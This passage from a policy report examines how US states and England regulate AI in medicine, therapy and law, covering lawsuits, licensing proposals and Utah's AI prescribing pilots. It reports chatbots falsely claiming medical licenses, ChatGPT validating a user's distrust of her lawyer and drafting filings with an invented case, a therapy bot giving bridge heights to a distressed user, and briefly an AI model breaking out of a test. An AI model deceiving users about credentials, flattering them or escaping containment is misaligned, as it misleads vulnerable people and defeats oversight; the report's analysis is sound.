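Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He objected that its restrictions were too broad, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The state's hospitals had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it (California Hospital Association, *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes*, 2026). At a clinic with hundreds of people waiting, confirming every score would take therapists' time away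 from treatment, but a mistaken low score could leave a suicidal patient at the end of the waiting list.

The bill would have done less about chatbots that people use at home. It defined therapeutic communication as happening "in a clinical or professional setting," so that part of the bill probably would not have covered someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot at home. The bill would have forbidden companies to advertise therapy through companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners.

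Newsom signed a broader but less detailed measure, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override AI recommendations, because he thought it would make the state's labor commissioner decide questions of clinical practice. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, asks what happens when a clinician has to resist a system the hospital has bought and wants everyone to use. Reserving a decision to a nurse gives her little control over it if the hospital can punish her for disagreeing with the software.

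### A chatbot with a license number

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose website Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) describes the complaint, in which a state investigator opened an account and talked to a character named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Emilie claimed to have attended medical school, said it could assess depression, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania medical license number.

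The company answered that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. This argument is reasonable when a user wants to write a hospital drama, since nobody would prosecute an actor for playing a surgeon, but it is weaker when a depressed user asks whether the doctor is real and the character replies with a license number.

Pennsylvania accused the company of enabling the unlawful practice of medicine, an offense that long predates chatbots. The state's most striking evidence, though, is that Emilie falsely claimed to have a license. If the court focuses on that claim, other companies can comply by stopping their chatbots from making it. But the court could instead hold that offering to assess depression was itself the practice of medicine, in which case a chatbot that made the same offer without claiming any title could also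 be unlawful.

Chatbots on sites other than Character.AI have also claimed to be licensed. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), the news organization Spotlight PA described symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted. The reporter wrote a description to create a doctor on sites that didn't already have one, so the test shows how easily users can get such claims, but not how often they come across them by accident.

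Several governments have directly banned false claims that an AI is licensed. California law forbids AI products to imply that their health advice comes from a licensed professional, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 903. Colorado's new chatbot law, which takes effect in 2027, covers other professions too, including dietitians and attorneys, as Tobey and colleagues report. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in March 2026 that would bar companies from implying that a chatbot holds a license in health care, law, accounting, finance and certain other fields. The FTC would enforce it, and people harmed by a violation could sue.

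These rules protect a title, much as certification does. They are fairly easy to enforce because an investigator only has to read the transcript. But like the FTC's order against DoNotPay, they don't cover bad advice given without a false claim.

A New York bill, S7263, which a Senate committee advanced in early 2026, would go much further. It would forbid a chatbot's owner to let it give any substantive advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, though the bill's title refers to chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. It covers medicine, law, engineering and about a dozen other professions. Users could sue for damages, and a notice that they were talking to a machine would not protect the owner. The bill would therefore extend the old uncertainty about what counts as practicing law or medicine to billions of conversations.

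### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and signed a release that ended the dispute. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the release made this impossible. According to Nippon, she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

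Two lawsuits and more than 60 filings followed, at least one of them citing a case that did not exist, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026, accusing it of unauthorized practice, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practice law, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026).

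OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, calling ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replied that it was suing the company, not the program, and that a company is responsible for its products. Nippon also argued that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon later cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that report, OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

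OpenAI's argument about intent fits the claims of interference and abuse of process better than the licensing claim, because unauthorized practice usually depends on what the defendant did rather than on intent. Illinois's definition of law practice includes preparing court papers and, in general, all advice to clients, and drafting a motion for a particular lawsuit fits that definition closely. Kalish thinks that a friend who had done the same for Dela Torre would clearly have broken the law. The harder question is whether OpenAI drafted the motion or Dela Torre drafted it herself with a tool, since people may lawfully represent themselves.

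The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Reynoso* would help Nippon, because the court treated the seller of bankruptcy software as the preparer of its customer's forms. But that seller sold only bankruptcy software and advertised legal expertise, while OpenAI sells a general-purpose model. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) quotes Eran Kahana, a lawyer who would look instead at "what a system is built to do and what it is built to refuse." On that view, OpenAI was at fault for not building its model to refuse the legal work.

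Nippon left out the Illinois law that seems to fit best, a 1917 statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services to customers. The bar used the same idea against the Chicago Motor Club in the 1930s. Nippon relied instead on an older law written for individuals.

Unusually for such a case, Nippon can document harm with its legal bills, whereas the bar never found an injured member of the motor club. But Dela Torre, not Nippon, received the advice, and she has not complained about it in this suit. Judges have other ways to deal with meritless filings. Pierga describes a Missouri appeals court that penalized a self-represented litigant $10,000 for an appeal with invented cases, and a Michigan litigant who had to pay $2,900. The litigants paid these penalties rather than the software makers, which gives an AI company little reason to fix its product.

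### When the reserved act is speech

Unlike ordinary speech, a prescription releases a drug. Therapy and legal advice, however, consist mostly of speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for states to get around that protection. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who only talks with her clients, challenged a state law against trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

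Eight of the nine justices disagreed. They held that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let a counselor affirm a young client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The lower courts therefore had to apply a much stricter test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states must be able to regulate medical treatment even when a professional delivers it through speech.

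Unlike the law in *Chiles*, a ban on AI therapy doesn't favor one opinion over another. The case also did not decide whether a state may require a license, because Chiles had one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law restricting certain subjects without taking sides would raise a harder question. Still, after *Chiles*, Illinois could not win a challenge to its ban merely by calling therapeutic conversation a treatment.

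The litigation over Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people in debt, concerns the licensing of lawyers. Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyer volunteers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to give free advice on answering debt collection suits. New York provides a simple form for this, but most people who are sued never respond and lose automatically. The volunteers feared prosecution for practicing law without a license. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the state could not enforce its ban against them while the case continued.

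The Second Circuit set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the ban restricted the volunteers' speech, but considered the ban content-neutral and told the trial court to apply a less demanding test. This test requires a state to show that its rule serves an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Evidence of harm would matter a great deal, and bar officials have often had trouble finding any. A rule against drafting court papers for other people would probably be easier to defend than one against telling them what a form means.

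An AI company would also have to show that the First Amendment protects what its model produces. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if the output has no protection of its own, users could argue that they have a right to receive the information. States can more safely restrict false claims to hold a license, because the Constitution gives little protection to misleading statements made to sell a product.

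### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Federal law can override state law, and AI companies have pressed Congress to use that power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any state law. It listed subjects that a future federal law should leave to the states, including child safety but not professional licensing.

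In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a more detailed outline. It proposed overriding state laws that unduly burden AI but keeping laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws. It also recommended that states not burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI.

Under that wording, older licensing laws would mostly survive. A state that makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to prescribe amlodipine would not be singling out AI by prohibiting software from prescribing it too. The newer therapy laws are more vulnerable to preemption because they include restrictions that exist only because the tool is AI. An Illinois therapist, for example, may judge a client's emotions but may not let AI do so. A legislature worried about federal preemption would have reason to define the reserved act without mentioning AI.

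The companies continued to support a federal approach. In late September 2026, as Newsom considered the latest California bills, executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Self-regulation by AI developers would differ from self-regulation by doctors because an AI company has no power over a competitor comparable to a medical board's power to take away a colleague's license.

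### What developers tell their users

Developers have their own rules on licensed work. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. News outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, denied this and said the model's behavior had not changed.

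A company that sold ChatGPT's answers as legal advice would break this policy. It is less clear how the policy applies to someone like Dela Torre, who wants advice for herself and gets it from ChatGPT. A prohibition that the product doesn't enforce mainly helps the developer argue that the user was at fault.

Anthropic's policy, as updated in September 2025, classifies legal, medical and financial advice as high-risk. A business that uses Claude to give such advice to consumers must have a qualified professional review it first and must disclose that it used AI. These requirements do not cover tools that one business sells to another. The policy comes closer to the old rule that a licensed person must answer for the work, but Anthropic has to detect violations among its own customers, and its strongest sanction is to stop serving them.

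### Bad advice or none

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. No court has tested his account. If it is accurate, access to the advice harmed him, because without it he might have gone to a doctor sooner.

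Stanford researchers found similar dangers in therapy chatbots in 2025. They told the chatbots that they had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were more than 25 meters tall. One chatbot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. Newer models may well do better, but a state cannot assume that every cheap app uses one.

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues against the ban, warning that it could deny residents safe and effective treatment. The foundation generally opposes such regulation, but some evidence supports its warning. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy,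 or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among depressed users had fallen by about half on average, considerably more than among people on the waiting list.

The study compared Therabot with a waiting list. That comparison fits people who would otherwise get no treatment, but it can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when a message seemed dangerous, which the maker of a free app might not do.

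The number of people without professional help is easier to see in law. People without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Two studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of self-represented litigants' filings. Some of these people surely made arguments that they could not have made alone. Others spent months on a case that a lawyer had correctly told them was over, as Nippon says Dela Torre did. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor interviewed by Pierga, thinks AI gives people access they would not otherwise have, but notes that its mistakes look convincing to those least able to spot them.

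Alaska's courts have taken a middle course by working with a technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers. The court system can decide what the chatbot covers and refer other questions to court staff. Illinois's therapy law makes no exception for a chatbot that has done well in trials. SB 903 would have exempted one that the FDA had cleared.

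## Permits and licenses for AI systems to perform reserved acts, 2025 and 2026

A state that bans AI therapy has no obvious way to allow a system that later proves safe and useful. Licensing the system, or the company that runs it, would provide a way. Several groups drafted such licenses for medicine in 2025 and 2026, while Utah began letting companies try some of the work under contract.

### A license modeled on a doctor's

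*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI much as states license people. By then the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Device rules fit general-purpose models badly, partly because nobody fixes the models' use in advance and partly because responsibility is divided. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that the rules work best for a tool with a single manufacturer, whereas one company may build the underlying model, a second may adapt it for clinics, and others may add plug-ins. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorized any generative model, according to Bressman. Companies had worked hard to keep their products from being classed as devices, or had relied on an exemption for software that supports a clinician's decision.

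Under the proposal, a system that renews blood pressure prescriptions would first have to pass technical tests of defined competencies, like a national board examination. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, as a new doctor does in residency. The scope of practice in its license would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, with how much autonomy and under what supervision.

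Each hospital or clinic would also have to approve the system for its own patients, just as hospitals decide which operations a licensed surgeon may perform there. The hospital or clinic could allow fewer functions than the license does, and switch the system off if local results fell below a set level. A precedent for this local review came in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of their hospital's cases.

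Every year, the developer would run updated tests and report how the system had performed with patients. A digital licensing board would receive complaints and could put the system on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke the license. The board would also publish a list of disciplined models.

Liability would depend on how autonomous the system was. If it held a restricted license or did high-risk work, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for its mistakes. As it gained autonomy, at first for low-risk work, liability would move to the developer. This arrangement is fair if the clinician can catch the system's mistakes. But a developer might prefer to keep a clinician in the process mainly to take the blame, so the board would have to check that the clinician was actually supervising the system.

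Bressman and his coauthors would prefer to have a new federal board license AI systems. Existing bodies could also share the work, with the FDA testing systems before use and state medical boards handling discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in JAMA in April 2026. A new federal office would certify systems, and its decisions would bind the states. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. He also criticized a White House plan for voluntary review of powerful models before release, because clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer." A model that is harmless when it schedules appointments could be dangerous when it sets insulin doses.

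### The Cicero Institute's bill

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is a model bill that would make AI much easier to license and harder to restrict. It would license the company that operates a system rather than the software. Class A licenses would cover services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice, Class B systems that the FDA has already cleared or approved, and Class C therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis.

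Each license also carries one of four autonomy levels. L0 is a voluntary level for systems that don't need a license. L1 covers advice that people rely on instead of a clinician's judgment for critical or urgent conditions. L2 lets a system act under the supervision of a human who can intervene, and L3 lets it act alone. Software that only suggested renewing amlodipine would need no license, because high blood pressure is a chronic condition. Software that sent the renewal to the pharmacy would need L2 with a supervising clinician or L3 without one.

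The state would have 30 days to say whether an application was complete and another 90 to decide it, or 120 if the research needed ethical review. If officials missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license for up to 90 days if it swore that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. The deadline would keep officials from blocking an application by ignoring it, but a company could also get a license before an understaffed office had finished checking its system.

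New licensees would normally spend two years under supervision, during which the state could limit where they worked and how many patients they took. These limits would not apply to patients in areas short of health professionals if a doctor referred them. This exception could be large because, according to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas.

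The two-thirds vote would protect AI companies entering the market, whereas licensing usually protects existing practitioners. The governor would appoint a nine-member board with four health professionals, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics and patient safety. Any general rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI may do, or made it harder to enter the market, would need six votes and written findings of a safety risk. Other licensing boards could not restrict licensed AI services at all. These limits would prevent doctors from shutting out competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did. The six-vote requirement would also let any four members block a new safety rule, and a governor who wanted to attract AI companies could choose all four.

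The Cicero Institute argues that patients already use consumer apps with no oversight, and that its license would at least guarantee them insurance and a way to seek compensation. But *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union of teachers and nurses, reports that health workers fear hospitals would use AI instead of hiring, especially in rural areas, and that clinicians who follow its recommendations would lose their own judgment. The nurses also worry that hospitals could use the bill's language against protecting professions to attack staffing rules. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident, recalled noticing during a visit that a patient's dementia was worse than anyone had recognized. He arranged a return visit within weeks and doubts that software would do the same.

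The union has jobs to protect. The bill requires malpractice insurance and a bond, and the state could fine a company or revoke its license, so Massey exaggerates when he says there would be no accountability. But the bill caps damages for pain and suffering during the supervised period, except in cases such as gross negligence, so patients would bear more of the risk while the state knew least about the system.

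### A practitioner under federal law

A state license might not be enough for an AI system to prescribe drugs, because federal law requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for many of them. Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 that January. It would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it as a device. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to Bressman.

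The bill would settle whether software can prescribe but keep the device review that Bressman and his coauthors think is unsuitable for general-purpose models. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states control. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state pilot can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether such systems need FDA review.

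Utah has promised not to enforce certain laws while Doctronic keeps to its contract, but it hasn't licensed any software. Naming a human as the prescriber may help under federal law, although a court could question whether someone who never saw the case really prescribed anything.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Doctronic's program can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list of drugs in its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce has 192 entries, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. It excludes controlled substances, as well as warfarin and lithium, which require regular blood tests. But it includes flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause dangerous ones, and the painkiller ketorolac, whose tablets patients should take for no more than five days. The ketorolac entry doesn't include a dosage form, so it could refer to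 the tablets or the eye drops. The system may refuse such requests, but a drug's inclusion on the list doesn't make every renewal safe.

The system reads the bottle's label, then checks a national network of prescription records. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Pharmacists know when a renewal came from AI and can also send it to a doctor.

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for the first time, in an acne pilot run by Nolla Health. The company's app costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The app serves adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and structured medical data, then picks from treatments approved in advance. It has to diagnose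 the patient, which the renewal system mostly does not have to do, but a mistake with a cream should usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner.

The Doctronic and Nolla programs both reduce supervision in three stages.

| Stage | Renewals | First prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
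| Doctor reviews every prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5 to 10 percent each month | A sample each week |

Both contracts preserve patients' right to seek legal remedies, but the newer one, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Michelle Mello of Stanford had criticized the earlier Doctronic contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries.

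Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor exercise plans. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is bringing in outside evaluators.

### Five months of renewals

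Utah has published results from the first five months of the Doctronic program. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives more detail. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 66 and wanted more information, such as lab results, on the other six or so. The doctors thought the system was right to refer 19 of the 28 and too cautious in referring the other nine.

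A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and found most of them acceptable. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 percent. But this second review could only raise the rate. Nobody reports asking a second doctor to review the renewals that the first approved, where some disagreement is just as likely.

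The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient misunderstood a question, the reviewer might have no way to know. The sample was also small. The state has since begun an independent review.

Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A comparison with similar patients who renewed through their usual clinics would help assess both safety and benefits, because some of those patients also run out of pills or get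 renewals without a proper check.

In August 2026 the program was still in its first stage, so these figures are for software working with a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in the second stage, but the company's contract requires a doctor to review every case in that stage.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that the system can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can.

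The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the program because a doctor was still approving each renewal. It also told the board members that they should have written their letter in a public meeting. Doctronic's proposal answers the clinical objection by noting that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. That is a fair comparison for a stable patient, but it doesn't show that the current standard is good enough. The state later set up a joint working group with the board. The State of Utah's undated slides, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, list what the state still lacks, including a framework for competency, scope and oversight.

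### Passing an exam and helping a patient

Bergman's team would require an AI system to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the U.S. medical licensing exam, then work under supervision for a period. Bressman thinks that passing such an exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark" for AI. Licensing exams do have some predictive value for people. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues found in 2007 that Canadian doctors with low communication scores on their licensing exam later drew more complaints from patients.

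Models' results when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people did with their help in a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 35 percent, and they were no better than the comparison group at choosing where to go. Some left out important details, and others didn't pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Tests using exam questions and simulated patients had not predicted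 these failures.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

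*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) found better results in almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians whose records system used GPT-4o to warn them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The software raised the warnings itself, so clinicians did not have to know what to ask. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients felt afterward. OpenAI took part in the study.

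Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgets to mention. The trials still show that licensing should involve testing the whole service with the people who will use it. Doctronic's system asks a set series of questions, so its users are less likely to leave things out than people who type into an empty chat box. An exam would not detect this advantage or the weaknesses of chatbots. Utah's first stage comes closer to this kind of test because real patients use the system, but the state still needs to find out what happened to them afterward.

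### Copies and updates

A newly licensed doctor with a dangerous habit can harm only their own patients, but a dangerous flaw in an AI system is present in every copy. The system therefore needs to meet a stricter standard, and a small trial can't show that it does.

Suppose doctors review 250 patients' renewals and find no dangerous mistakes. If the system makes such a mistake with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is

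(1 − p)^250

A system that makes a dangerous mistake in about 1.2 percent of renewals would have a 5 percent chance of completing the first stage without one. A clean first stage therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 100. A clean record for all 1,250 patients in the first two stages would lower the upper limit on the rate to about one in 400. The true rate could still be one in 500, which would mean 200 dangerous mistakes a year if the system renewed 100,000 prescriptions annually.

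Mistakes that depend on a rare combination of circumstances are even easier to miss. If a system never asked about pregnancy before renewing lisinopril, the question might not matter for any of the first 250 patients. Sampling in the third stage could take months to find such a mistake. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made two dangerous mistakes, a 10 percent sample would have only a 19 percent chance of including either one. Over a year the chance of including at least one would rise to 92 percent, but the reviewer would still have to recognize it. A pharmacist might catch some of these mistakes first, but a pharmacy's own AI would help less if it ran on the same model and missed the same things.

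A regulator can stop all copies of an AI system at once, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars, and the developer can correct them together. This makes discipline faster, but stopping a system that prescribes would also leave all of its patients looking for another prescriber on the same day. The Cicero bill requires each company to have a plan for this.

After an update, the licensed system is no longer exactly the one that was tested. Mello warns of "scope creep," in which a company changes a tool after adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests of the kind the system had been too cautious about. That might help many patients, but it would also change which renewals the system treats as safe. The contract sets benchmarks for each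 stage but doesn't require the company to repeat the first stage after an update.

The yearly retesting that Bressman and his coauthors propose could leave a faulty update in use for months. The Cicero bill would make companies keep a copy of every version's logic for two years so that investigators could replay a patient's case. But it exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose model. If that firm changed or withdrew the model, investigators might not be able to reproduce a decision that hurt a patient.

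A regulator could also test each new version on cases that doctors had already reviewed, before any patient used it. It could reuse the cases because a fresh copy of the software, unlike a human doctor, would have no memory of the answers, as long as the regulator kept the cases out of the developer's training data. The regulator would have to keep adding cases, because old ones wouldn't reveal a new kind of mistake.

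### Permission to do legal work

Proposals for legal AI are less developed than those for medicine. *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) describes three options discussed by a partnership between the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. Courts could exempt AI tools built for legal help from the ban on unauthorized practice if the tools met certain conditions. They could set up supervised pilots, as Utah did in 2020. Or they could limit the ban to human conduct, which would open the market to all AI tools without testing any of them. The institute's parent company, Thomson Reuters, sells legal AI and would benefit from looser restrictions.

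One participant argued that AI can't commit unauthorized practice because it isn't a person. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help center, replied that the company behind it is a person. He also said that the standard for Utah's pilot was whether a service was better than "the absolute nothing" that people have now. This is a much lower standard than matching a lawyer, and it is reasonable for a tenant who would otherwise miss a court date. But advice can be worse than nothing, for example if it leads the tenant to stop paying rent. To apply this standard, a court would need to compare the service's users with people who got no help.

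Colin Rule, who runs a company that resolves disputes online, said he once left a market as soon as a state bar sent him a letter about unauthorized practice. Companies like his mainly want to know the rules before they start.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors' firms in England, announced that it had used existing law to authorize Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its services range from a £2 reminder letter to the papers for a small claims hearing. Conducting litigation is one of England's six reserved activities, so the firm needed authorization to do it.

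The regulator licensed the firm rather than the software, which didn't have to take an exam. It asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and deal with invented facts. The system may not suggest case law, an area where the regulator thought the risk of invention was high. It needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, a co-founder and former litigator, planned to check every document at first and samples later.

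Small debts suit this arrangement because the steps are standard, the amounts are limited, and the debtor has a reason to point out mistakes. But many debtors never reply to a claim. The court can then enter judgment without examining whether they owe the money, so Garfield's own checks may be the only checks on the claim.

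## How the three kinds of rule perform on the same cases

England could authorize Garfield.Law because a firm that files debt claims deals with a court and has named solicitors. Authorizing firms would do little about a model that breaks out of a test before it is sold. Whether a rule should attach to acts, models or use cases depends a good deal on the case. The five cases below cover most of what legislators have worried about.

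For each case, a legislature would want to know whether it can state the rule clearly, who would notice a breach, who would be held responsible, how easily people could avoid the rule, and whether the rule would still work on the next model. Nobody has tested the three kinds of rule side by side, so the ratings in the table are judgments. The reasoning about each case is also a judgment, except where it cites a source.

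| Case | Act-based rule | Model-based rule | Use-case-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI renews a prescription | Strong: a clear act that a pharmacist sees | Weak: no duties about prescribing | Good for a product sold to prescribe, poor for a general assistant |
| General chatbot advises on an eviction | Weak for advice, better for court filings | Weak | Weak: nobody sold it as legal help |
| Open-weight model gives medical advice at home | Weak for advice, but still controls access to drugs | Some effect before release, little afterward | Covers only models offered for medical use |
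| AI agent breaks into another company | Clear ban, but blame is hard to assign | Strongest, if it covers testing | Weak before anyone sells the system |
| Powerful model used only by its developer | Weak unless the law reserves new acts | Strongest, if it applies before release | Weak |

### Five cases

A legislature can state the act-based rule on prescriptions in one sentence: no renewal may reach a pharmacy unless an authorized person or system has approved it. The pharmacist may notice a breach, and the holder of the permission is responsible for mistakes. The rule still applies when a new model comes out, though the state may need to test the model before extending the existing permission to it. The easiest way around the rule is for a doctor to approve AI renewals without reading them. Even if the doctor approves hundreds a day, the pharmacist sees nothing unusual. A use-case rule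 could help here by requiring the seller to prove that the software works.

Legal advice is much harder. Suppose a tenant gets a notice to leave within three days and asks a general chatbot what to do. The chatbot might explain the notice, tell her that an unrepaired leak gives her a defense, or write her reply to the court. Courts have never agreed on which of these counts as practicing law. Missouri's definition covers only paid advice, so giving the same answer about the leak might be illegal if the tenant is a subscriber but legal if she uses the free plan.

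Few people would notice a breach, because the landlord never sees the conversation and the tenant may not know that the advice was wrong. The developer could search its transcripts, but it would be looking for evidence against itself. A model-based rule does not require the developer to get housing law right. Europe's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps tenants do so.

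An act-based rule works better here if it covers court filings instead of advice. A court sees every filing and could require people to disclose when AI drafted one. But such a rule would not help a tenant who moved out because a chatbot wrongly told her she had no defense.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's involvement. Suppose a man runs one at home and asks whether to stop taking apixaban, a blood thinner, before having a tooth pulled. A wrong answer could lead to a stroke, but no company takes part in the conversation or keeps a record of it. The man may lawfully treat himself, and the developer can argue that it only published something, like the author of a medical handbook. An act-based rule still has some effect, because the model can't get him a drug that a pharmacist refuses to release.

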